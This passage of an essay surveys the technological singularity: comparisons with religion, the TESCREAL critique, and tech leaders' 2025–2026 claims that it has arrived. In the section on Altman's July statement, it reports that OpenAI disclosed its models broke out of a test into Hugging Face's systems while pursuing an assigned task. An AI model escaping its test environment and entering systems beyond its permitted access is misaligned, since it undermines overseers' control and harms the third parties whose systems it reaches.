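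The parallels are close for the new bodies and the escape from death, but the dualism fits less well. Moravec and Kurzweil think a mind is a pattern that can run on different machines, much as a tune can be played on different instruments. Unlike a soul, which can outlive every body, the pattern is lost if nothing physical stores it. Geraci's point is therefore about what the two men value, since both treat the mind as precious and the body as a burden. Their books also lack a last judgement. Ancient apocalypses promised suffering readers that God would punish their oppressors, whereas Moravec's simulations would bring back the dead regardless of how they had lived.

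Geraci also recognized that some writers fit the pattern only partly. The roboticist Kevin Warwick, for example, expected people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. The pattern fits Vinge and Yudkowsky even less well, because both thought superhuman machines might wipe people out.

#### Where the idea came from

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) makes the stronger claim that belief in superhuman machines and uploading results from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. Resemblance alone can't show this, because people everywhere fear death and might invent similar hopes independently. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) offers a more specific reason to suspect inheritance. Kurzweil promises that the same mind, with its memories and personality, will continue forever. That resembles the Christian afterlife more than Hindu or Buddhist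 rebirth, in which the personality does not survive.

Geraci used Japan as a comparison. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that looked like a Buddhist sculpture. Geraci concluded that a culture's religion affects how it receives robots. This is plausible, but his examples show how people welcomed robots, not what they expected of superintelligence. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese company SoftBank, said in 2017 that he expected the singularity within thirty years, though he had studied in California.

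#### How much influence it had

Geraci's evidence of influence is uneven. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic. He recruited respondents partly through a robotics website, so they may not represent even hobbyists. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these ideas. He also counted the 2008 special issue of *IEEE Spectrum* as proof of the movement's importance, although most of its writers rejected the singularity, and by that standard almost any publicity would confirm his thesis.

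Geraci's boldest example is American spending on nanotechnology. Kurzweil testified in favour of a research bill that President Bush signed in December 2003, and Geraci wrote that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending. But federal funding had already risen from about $464 million in 2001 to about $863 million in 2003. The law does include a provision for officials to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing AI that exceeds human capacity. This is good evidence that legislators had heard of the singularity, but much weaker evidence that the idea influenced their spending.

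### The "rapture for nerds"

The best-known comparison of the singularity to religion is a joking phrase, "the Rapture for nerds". A character uses it in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, according to the SF Encyclopedia. Many evangelical Christians expect a Rapture, in which Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. A Los Angeles Review of Books article, *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, credits MacLeod with the first use of the phrase and calls it dismissive and ironic.

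In the novel, however, the nerds are right. They upload themselves, become superhuman, and turn out to be conscious, though their enemies take them for empty programs. Shalizi's *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* lists the singularity among the book's serious political and ethical questions. As the joke spread, people left out the plot. In a 2008 essay that dismissed the singularity as a religious rather than a scientific vision, the journalist John Horgan attributed the phrase to MacLeod himself, without mentioning the character.

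Enthusiasts have had trouble escaping the "Geek Rapture" label. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* responds to the novelist William Gibson, who had used a version of it. The post argues that the singularity is atheist because it would make gods unnecessary. It also predicts that people will replace God's imaginary powers with real ones, which a critic could quote as evidence for the comparison with religion.

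### Lanier's half manifesto

The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who knew many believers in the singularity, criticized their creed in *One Half a Manifesto* and called it "cybernetic totalism" (Lanier, 2000). He wrote that its followers hold that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, and that people are nothing more than such patterns. They dismiss subjective experience, think that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and trust faster hardware to make computers better in every respect. These beliefs lead them to what Lanier called an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, in which computers soon take control of matter and life.

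Lanier objected to this last belief, arguing that software does not improve as hardware does. He told readers they could judge this objection separately from his views on the other beliefs. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed an hour to index its files. His new one was far faster, but it held so many more files that the job took all night. For many tasks, the work grows faster than the data. If a task takes time proportional to the square of the data, and both the data and the computer's speed grow 1,024-fold, the task takes 1,024 times as long as before.

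He also thought software was brittle, meaning that it "breaks before it bends". A single mistake can stop a program, and each new layer of code has to work with all the old ones. He foresaw "a planet of helpdesks", where nearly everyone would work to keep the machines running.

This was a reasonable forecast for software that programmers write line by line. Lanier complained that such software requires perfection in a statistical universe, and developers later made progress by building statistical systems. Neural networks learn from examples and can usually handle a misspelled word or a blurred photograph. Language models now also write and repair much of the conventional code that Lanier expected to keep people busy.

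Lanier's argument about responsibility has aged better. He compared cybernetic totalism to Marxism because both claimed to explain life completely and predicted a fixed course of history. He feared that people who treat technology as independent of human choices will stop making those choices. In one of his examples, Americans borrowed money they did not need so that a simple credit-scoring program would rate them as reliable. The program looked intelligent only because people had adapted their behaviour to suit it.

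Lanier's readers took the criticism more calmly than the word "totalism" might suggest. On the Extropians' mailing list, Anders Sandberg partly agreed, admitting that there was a lot of badly thought-out writing about the technological future, some of it his own. Kurzweil, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, accepted Lanier's view that subjective experience is real and important. The six beliefs therefore need not be held together, since the most famous defender of the last one rejected the third.

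### Proudfoot on software immortals

In "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", a chapter in the 2012 volume edited by Eden and colleagues, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot called the belief that a future AI will give people eternal life as software "technological supernaturalism". She argued that it has the same weaknesses as the religious belief in eternal life.

Proudfoot's main objection concerns identity. Suppose that a computer runs two copies of a dead woman, A and B, and that each copy is the woman. If A is identical to her and she is identical to B, then A must be identical to B. But A and B can have different conversations at the same time, so they are two people. At least one is therefore a mere copy, and since neither has a better claim to be the woman, both are. Proudfoot concluded that a single copy is a mere copy as well, because whether it is the woman cannot depend on whether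 someone makes another.

An uploader can answer, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, that survival matters more than strict identity, and that having a faithful successor is about as good as living on. This avoids the contradiction but is a smaller promise than eternal life. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen accepted Proudfoot's comparison with religion but dismissed her argument about identity as "analytic nitpicking". In his view, people remain themselves through continuity, even as their bodies and personalities change. Like Chalmers, he therefore accepted gradual replacement, but he thought that a computer simulation created decades after a person's death would not be that person.

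Proudfoot also questioned why superhuman minds would revive anyone. Some of the writers she discussed expected them to do so out of love or a sense of duty, which attributes human motives to beings that are supposed to be far beyond people. This assumption resembles Yudkowsky's early belief that a superintelligence would automatically be good.

Proudfoot explained the idea's appeal with terror management theory, according to which people cling to certain beliefs because those beliefs protect them from the fear of death. She added that this does not show the singularity hypothesis to be false, just as it would not disprove a religion's claims. Many people who quote the phrase "rapture for nerds" leave out that qualification.

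### From religion to ideology: the TESCREAL argument

Some critics thought the religious comparison missed the politics. Ali argued in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* that Geraci had overlooked how closely race and religion are connected. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made race and power central in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements.

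| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, life and freedom should expand without limit |
| Singularitarianism | A singularity is coming, and people should help to make it a good one |
| Cosmism | Minds should spread through space and transform it |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason much better |
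| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Protecting the very long-term future is a leading moral priority |

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. The best evidence for a link is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society a few years later. The seven movements also shared members, mailing lists and donors. Yudkowsky, for example, went on from the Extropians and the Singularity Institute to build up the rationalist community.

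"The TESCREAL Bundle" argues that racist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. Bostrom's racist 1996 email to the Extropians' list, for which he apologized in 2023, is some direct evidence of such attitudes. But one man's email cannot show how common those views are among thousands of engineers, and biased data or careless testing can make a system discriminate even if its makers have never heard of transhumanism.

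#### Does the ancestry matter?

An idea can have a bad history and still be sound. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but nobody rejects the correlation coefficient for that reason. Gebru and Torres could answer that statistics has no goal, whereas transhumanism still aims to produce better people. But American eugenicists had more than 60,000 people sterilized, many of them by force, while most transhumanists want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves. Even with free choice, people with a disability might face more prejudice if most parents avoided having children with it.

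#### Does the label fit?

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the seven movements as only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. They disagree about AI. Kurzweil wants people to merge with superintelligent machines, while Yudkowsky's institute is campaigning for a treaty to stop anyone from building them. The Extropian Max More doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, and many effective altruists donate to malaria prevention. In its summary of the paper, the organization Globaia notes that not everyone in these movements holds all the views the paper describes, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these movements.

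The label therefore works better as a description of what members of these groups find important than as a guide to what they want governments to do. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky want opposite policies, but both think superintelligence will decide humanity's future, and both give less attention to the workers and minorities whom current AI systems may harm.

#### Does the ideology drive the race?

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, examines how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. The companies' early history gives some support to an ideological explanation, since DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through the Singularity Summit. But profit and national rivalry could sustain the race without any ideology. In February 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese company that did not grow out of these Californian circles, called AGI the company's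 primary objective. The movements probably help to explain who started the race and how its leaders talk about it, but are less useful for explaining why so many companies joined later.

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, stresses that AGI has "undefined" uses. An engineer can test a bridge against the heaviest load it should carry, but nobody can list everything that people will ask of a general-purpose machine. This argument is strong, and it does not depend on any of the history above, including that of eugenics.

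### Becker and the salesmen of the future

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, continued the ideological criticism in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He traces Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence, immortality and space colonies back through science fiction and earlier prophets of life in space. He calls the result an ideology of technological salvation. He says this ideology reduces every problem to a technical one, makes the growth of technology companies look like a moral duty, and offers believers a way to transcend death and other human limits. He argues that billionaires use these imagined futures to justify what they already want to do.

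Becker also argues that many of the promises are physically unrealistic, a claim that is easier to test than one about motives. Mars, for example, has toxic soil, hardly any air and dangerous radiation, so even a badly damaged Earth would be a better refuge. He objects to endless growth because humanity's energy use, now about 20 terawatts, would equal the Sun's entire output in roughly a thousand years if it grew by 3 per cent a year.

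This calculation shows that growth cannot continue forever, but it does not rule out a singularity in 2045. Twenty years of growth at 3 per cent would raise energy use by only about 80 per cent. Becker's account of motives does not rule one out either. A company that profits from a forecast has a reason to exaggerate, which is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but the forecast may still be right. Profit also poorly explains some believers' views, since Yudkowsky's institute wants a treaty that would cost AI companies a great deal of money. Becker could reply that frightening warnings advertise how powerful the products are.

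### Judging the premises

Critics sometimes treat the religious comparison as if it were a refutation. In another chapter of the 2012 volume, Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors called believers in the singularity fideists, people who rely on faith without sufficient evidence. They compared the singularity to a miracle because it is an important, distant event that nobody has seen. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov’s Rapture* answered that authors who think the singularity improbable should give their arguments against it. Vinge replied to the chapter that forecasters can rarely run decisive experiments, so they should compare several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind entrepreneurs having a little faith, since without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

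Believers in the singularity do offer arguments for it. Eden and colleagues set out the case from acceleration: technological progress has long been speeding up, there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades, and if it does, the results will transform human life. Modis rejected the second premise because he expected growth to follow an S-curve. The strength of his objection doesn't depend on whether Kurzweil's views are religious.

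Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, calls Kurzweil's latest book a "secular eschatology" and his dates a metaphysical conviction. She has good evidence about his tone. In one dialogue, a sceptic named Cassandra asks whether a machine will exceed all human abilities by 2029, and Kurzweil answers, "Correct." But his dates are the part of his work that least resembles religious doctrine, because readers can check whether they turn out to be wrong.

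Geraci is more careful than many people who cite him to separate the religious content of these books from the accuracy of their predictions. He wrote that the religious content deserves debate whether or not the predictions are accurate. He doubts the predictions for a different reason. In *Engineering Prophecies*, for example, he considers machines that answer email, and he thinks the step from such tools to godlike machines is much larger than proponents admit.

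### Believers who welcome the comparison

Some religious people see the resemblance as a point in the singularity's favour. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Exponential Change* presents accelerating progress as something Mormon prophecy has long anticipated. Mormons believe they live in the "Dispensation of the Fullness of Times", when God restores all the truths and powers of earlier ages. Their founder, Joseph Smith, taught that people can keep growing in intelligence and godliness, and the association compares this to growth that builds on itself.

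The association is less fatalistic than Kurzweil. It describes Moore's law as a record of human effort and a parable about faith and works, since chips improve only because people believe they can and then do the work. It also rejects the view that faster is automatically better, and its members commit to preparing for the risks. A religious version of the idea can leave more room for human choice than a secular one, which weakens Lanier's suggestion that eschatology leads people to give up responsibility.

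A writer for the Buddhist magazine Tricycle felt that merging with machines would be somehow inauthentic. The bioethicist James Hughes had earlier argued in the same magazine that Buddhism has no such objection, because it teaches that nobody has a permanent, authentic self to betray. His argument also undermines Kurzweil's promise that uploading would preserve the self, since it implies that there is no lasting self to preserve.

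### What the comparison can explain

The comparison with religion is most useful for explaining why the singularity attracts people. In The Guardian's *God in the Machine*, the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn describes becoming absorbed in Kurzweil's ideas after leaving evangelical Christianity. She found that most transhumanists were atheists who saw themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment, even when they spoke of "transcendence" and "eternal life". Her account fits Proudfoot's explanation well, though it is only one person's.

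It also explains some of the imagery. In 2010 a member of the LessWrong forum suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. This thought experiment, known as Roko's basilisk, closely resembles Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* points out that the community returns to religious stories even though it aims to perfect human reason and looks down on religion. Geraci noted that transhumanist groups can give their members a sense of purpose and belonging, as churches do.

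None of this makes the singularity more or less likely. If a group of people believes in it, their belief should change an outsider's estimate according to the rule

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the belief if the singularity is coming ÷ chance of the belief if it is not).

Suppose the idea is so comforting that 80 per cent of the group would believe it whether or not it was true. Their belief then doesn't change the odds that it is true. A critic who shows that believers fear death has given outsiders a good reason to ignore the believers' confidence. But an outsider who put the chance of a singularity at 30 per cent because of evidence about computers should still put it at 30 per cent.

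## Technology leaders announce the singularity, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 most AI researchers had replaced "singularity" with narrower terms, and many outsiders knew the idea mainly as a joke about nerds and the Rapture. Between June 2025 and December 2026, leaders of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Stripe and Anthropic revived the word, announcing that the singularity had begun or soon would. Some had known the idea for years. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. Sam Altman of OpenAI remembered discussing it with colleagues "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

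### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He expected it to feel undramatic, because people get used to each new ability and ask for the next. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, for example, soon wonders when it will write a novel. He thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant.

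Altman described three feedback loops behind the change. AI helps researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no system was yet rewriting itself without people. Income from AI pays for more data centres. And robots may one day mine the materials and run the factories that make more robots. He gave no rates for these loops, though the outcome depends on them. A million robots that double every year become about a billion in ten years, but their number shrinks if each robot builds less than one replacement before it wears out.

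Altman's two main images do not fit together well. An event horizon is a one-way boundary, but he also wrote that progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way from every date, which was Kelly's objection to Kurzweil, so its shape is no reason to put a horizon in 2025.

Altman proposed that developers should first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which serves people's short-term wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long run. The first step resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but Altman did not explain how to discover what people collectively want. He asked for a public conversation about it to start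 soon.

Readers argued about both Altman's claim and his tone. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, thought new research on self-improving AI supported Altman. The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, pointed out that the persuasion begins with Altman's title, which makes an enormous change sound manageable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was reassuring people about a process that would go badly by default. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025), one user regretted that Altman hadn't mentioned AI companions, and another compared his prose to that of an AI that produces only platitudes.

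Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likened many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches" and read his post as arguing that AI is all upside. That is somewhat unfair, because he also predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear. Readers could check some of his predictions. For example, he expected systems that produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and by that autumn AI had solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades.

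### Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla and SpaceX, made the next announcement on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, co-founder of Singularity University. "We have entered the technological singularity," he said, comparing it to an event horizon because there is no way back. LaPresse (2026) reported this on 7 January, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Musk expected an age of extraordinary abundance to follow.

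By the end of the month he was calling the present "just the very early stages of the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported. He was reacting to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another. He added that people use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power; the figure is about one part in twenty trillion. Because energy use is a poor measure of intelligence, almost all of the singularity would still lie ahead by this standard, however intelligent machines became.

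Musk's past predictions are a reason for caution. Electrek (2026) reported that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it did not arrive.

Hassabis used a more careful image when he ended Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated whether to end with it. He also said that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in", which would put people inside it already. In a clearer version, quoted in againstmoloch's *AI Radar #27*, he said that people will look back and realize they were standing in the foothills. At Stanford in June, he said they would look back this way in ten years, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

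Nobody can check in 2026 what people will realize in 2036, but Hassabis also made two more specific claims. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that AGI could arrive within four years. At Stanford, he said it could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times faster. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would mean about a hundred times as much change per year.

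He was still using the image on 3 December, when he spoke at MIT. According to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the conversation, he thought current systems lacked two things that AGI needs, consistency and real originality. They do very hard tasks well and then fail at basic ones. On originality, he said that coming up with something like the Riemann hypothesis is often much harder than proving it.

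### "In the singularity"

In July 2026, Altman went further than Hassabis. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*. "This is the moment." He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He did not define the word, but ABC News took him to mean that AI could now improve itself and that the resulting progress might be hard to control.

OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which some people took as a sign that Altman was right. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said escaping human control would be only one part of a singularity, and that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These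 models were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Jackson's objection works well against the claim that the models had become independent beings. It is less relevant to an intelligence explosion, which does not require machines to choose their own goals. Good's ultraintelligent machine could design its successor because someone told it to. A machine can also be unsafe when people supply its goal, as Yudkowsky's example of the burning building shows.

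In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Marcus tested the claim against several definitions. People could still switch the machines off, had not merged with them, and could still see some way into the future. To test Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made about AGI and counted no more than two that AI could do, though this was before the autumn's mathematical results. He mainly complained that none of the executives had said what they meant, and he found Hassabis's "foothills" safer than the rest.

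### Stripe dates it to New Year's Day

The payments company Stripe (2026) gave the most precise date, writing to its investors on 19 August 2026 that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". The founders, Patrick and John Collison, signed the letter with Will Gaybrick, its president of technology and business. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the letter first, and a spokesperson confirmed to Payments Dive that it was genuine. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) later quoted it as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity". The original wording is more modest, because a company can decide to treat a date as a turning point without claiming to have discovered one.

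The three signatories called the term "singularity" "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and distanced themselves from predictions of the end of the world. They used it to mean a large upward break in long-run trends, such as growth in the number of new firms.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Stripe's net revenue, first half of 2026 | Up 41 per cent in a year |
| Stripe's free cash flow, first half of 2026 | Up 43 per cent in a year |
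| New sign-ups to Stripe | Up 50 per cent in a year, the largest rise so far |
| Incorporations through Atlas, its service for founding companies | More than doubled |
| Revenue of the median new customer | 50 per cent above the previous year's group at the same stage |

Stripe's revenue grew at the rate Hanson had calculated for an economy that keeps pace with its computers, but many successful companies have grown as fast without a singularity. Stripe's customers are also unusual. They include 88 per cent of the firms on the Forbes list of fifty leading AI companies, and Stripe acknowledges in the letter that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Atlas now handles more than a quarter of all incorporations in Delaware, so some of its growth may have come from taking customers from lawyers and rival services.

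Census data is better evidence because it does not depend on Stripe's share of the market. Kahn cites an analysis of it by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen 20 per cent since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute credits AI agents for letting one person do work that used to need employees. That is plausible, though people also start one-person firms when they cannot find a job. One year of data cannot show whether firm creation will keep growing faster or has jumped once to a higher level.

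The Collisons and Gaybrick also invited investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, up from somewhat more than $100 trillion. They wrote that the world would be 80 per cent of the way there if everyone produced as much as the average person in Ireland. Foreign companies inflate the Irish figure by booking profits in the country. An economy that grows at an ordinary 3 per cent a year becomes ten times larger in 78 years, so reaching the target would not necessarily require a singularity.

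The letter was mainly about the purchase of OpenRouter, a start-up that directs customers' requests to different AI models. TechSpot concluded that Stripe's singularity "is all about money". The blog ftav mocked the letter's "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty", although the letter had admitted that nobody knew in detail how AI would change the world.

### Clark quotes Vinge to the IMF

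On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He published the speech two days later in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He then quoted Vinge's 1993 essay, including its description of a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

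Clark defined the singularity by the speed of progress, which put him closer to von Neumann than to Vinge, whose definition required superhuman intelligence. Clark did say that AI systems were more capable and efficient than the vast majority of software engineers, but outperforming most people in one field falls short of Vinge's standard.

The quotation about discarding models also seems inconsistent with a forecast Clark gave in the same appearance, because people would not yet have to discard an economic model that could forecast output four years into the singularity. According to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news report, Clark said that Anthropic's internal models showed the American economy growing from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030 if technology kept advancing. That would require growth of about 10 per cent a year, several times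 the usual rate.

Clark expected the growth to come from faster research. He thought AI might reverse the long decline in research productivity that Thorstad had stressed. 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile of Clark, reports that he suggested a billion virtual scientists might join the world's roughly ten million human ones. That would be about a hundredfold increase in researchers, but if each doubling of their number made discovery 50 per cent faster, it would make discovery only about fifteen times faster.

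Clark said that AI was still under human control but that governments had only a few years left to put safeguards in place, and he called for strict international rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) covered his speech alongside a note by IMF staff, who expected infrastructure and the pace of adoption to determine how much economies gain from AI.

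### "On the eve of the singularity"

*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, in an interview released on 6 December 2026, Altman agreed with people in San Francisco who thought humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said that people were in it, so he seemed to be moving the event back into the future.

Altman's 2025 and December statements are compatible, because someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. His July statement contradicts the December one unless he meant different events. In July he may have meant the general speed-up, and in December what the next generation of models could do. He expected those models, given a lot of computing power, to invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps even space elevators or nanobots.

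Altman's view of the risks had changed more than his timing. He said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if developers started full recursive self-improvement. He now wanted AI companies to accept common limits on how fast and how far it could go, though he called himself a natural-born accelerationist and regretted reaching this conclusion. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes his reason, that people should still be able to "understand and make good predictions about the future". The limits were thus meant to avoid crossing Vinge's prediction horizon. Altman did not think they had to last forever, because he expected people to become more intelligent too.

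Altman also thought gross domestic product might fall while people became much better off, whereas Clark forecast that it would rise by nearly half. The two may be describing similar futures. If AI cuts the price of a $100 service to $1, total spending on it can fall even though customers lose nothing. Adjusting for inflation is supposed to correct for this, but it works poorly for new products. If Altman is right, a singularity could be hard to see in the statistics Nordhaus used to look for one.

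### Seven statements and three readings

The leaders used one word for several events, and they rarely kept to one of the three readings.

| Statement | Where it places the present | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025: "past the event horizon" | Early in a takeoff | Accelerating change, with a first stage of an intelligence explosion |
| Musk, January 2026: "entered" | Inside the singularity | Accelerating change, described with the image of a horizon |
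| Hassabis, May 2026: "foothills" | Before the main event | Accelerating change that leads to AGI |
| Altman, July 2026: "in the singularity" | Inside | None stated |
| Stripe, August 2026: "January 1st" | Inside for almost eight months | Accelerating change |
| Clark, October 2026: "here" | Inside since some time in 2026 | Accelerating change, supported with Vinge's words about a horizon |
| Altman, December 2026: "on the eve" | Just before | Intelligence explosion and prediction horizon |

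Most of them relied on accelerating change, the reading in which no date on the curve is special, so well-informed people could look at the same technology and place the start in 2025, on New Year's Day 2026 or in the future. An intelligence explosion would be easier to date, because people could check whether AI was designing its successors without them. In the summer of 2026 it was not. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", a term for the curve that doesn't require a date.

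### Fortune puts the question to six people

On 21 November 2026 *Fortune* published a package of articles called "Welcome to the Singularity". In the lead article, Kahn treated the singularity as open to interpretation but the "extraordinary acceleration of change" as beyond debate. Whether change in general is accelerating had been one of the main points in dispute since the work of Modis and Nordhaus. Kahn's examples from software and mathematics support the narrower claim that change is accelerating in those fields.

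A companion piece, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), collected six people's views on consciousness, values and merging with machines. The editors took most of the views from blogs, podcasts and earlier articles, so the speakers were not responding to one another.

#### Values

*Fortune* quoted two chief executives, Amodei and Altman, on whether AI can be good, but did not quote a philosopher. Amodei described the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which encourages the model to think of itself as an ethical, balanced person. He compared it to a letter from a dead parent that a child opens on reaching adulthood. Altman said he got nervous when he heard that people took their model being "a nice guy" as a sign that they had solved alignment well enough to keep training. He thought the problem always came back to "aligned to whose values?", and asked what should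 happen if parts of humanity disagree.

Yudkowsky's readers had asked him nearly the same question in 2008. Altman had not answered it in his own 2025 essay, which assumed that there is something people "collectively really want". The question applies to other developers as well as Amodei, because a company that trains a model to follow its users' instructions, or a government's rules, has also decided whose values matter.

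In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the philosopher Cave (2026) argued that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, and that if AGI is to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. Mindful of what happened to the utopias of the twentieth century, he recommended a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope. Danaylov similarly demanded that people settle the purpose of a technology before its speed. Cave's essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to one of the companies whose plans people's decisions about AGI would have to govern.

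#### Merging

Kurzweil told *Fortune* that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans", the argument he had used in 2005. He now advises a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. The philosopher Susan Schneider warned that a person who replaces too much of their brain may end their own life without knowing it, even if the resulting being is conscious. Kurzweil's definition may show that the enhanced being would count as human, but it does not address her doubt that it would be the same person. Chalmers thought gradual replacement could preserve a person, or come close enough, so the disagreement is about how much continuity survival requires.

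#### Consciousness

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who works for Google DeepMind, expected many researchers, perhaps most, to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that AIs are not conscious and must stay that way. They could both be right, since Shevlin was predicting what researchers would think and Suleyman was making a claim about the AIs themselves. Suleyman's demand that AIs remain unconscious also suggests that he does not rule out machine consciousness, since there would be no need to prevent something impossible.

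### Many agents instead of one mind

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, another essay from the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) question whether superintelligence will be a single machine, as most earlier writers pictured it and as Altman's phrase "a brain for the world" suggests. They think AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. They argue that major transitions in the history of life, from the first multicellular organisms to human culture, came from individuals combining, and they expect the next intelligence explosion to happen the same way.

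Earlier versions of the idea include Damien Sullivan's comparison of companies to superhuman minds and Vinge's suggestion that a computer network might wake up. By 2026, however, developers were running teams of AI agents. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical paradigms and recursive self-improvement.

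A group of agents has to put effort into coordination that a single mind doesn't need. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, but a thousand can form 499,500, so large groups of agents, like large human organizations, need managers, shared records or markets to avoid spending all their time on messages. Unlike employees, agents can copy one another exactly and work without rest, but they may also copy one another's mistakes.

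If Bratton and colleagues are right, aligning each model will not be enough, because well-behaved agents might cause harm together, much as well-behaved traders can cause a crash. They therefore want people to learn how to govern the whole network, including the people in it. This shifts the question from what values a machine should have to what rules its society should have, but leaves open who writes those rules. A rapid runaway also remains possible, because a society of agents could do AI research and improve its own members.

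### Enthusiasts on Reddit

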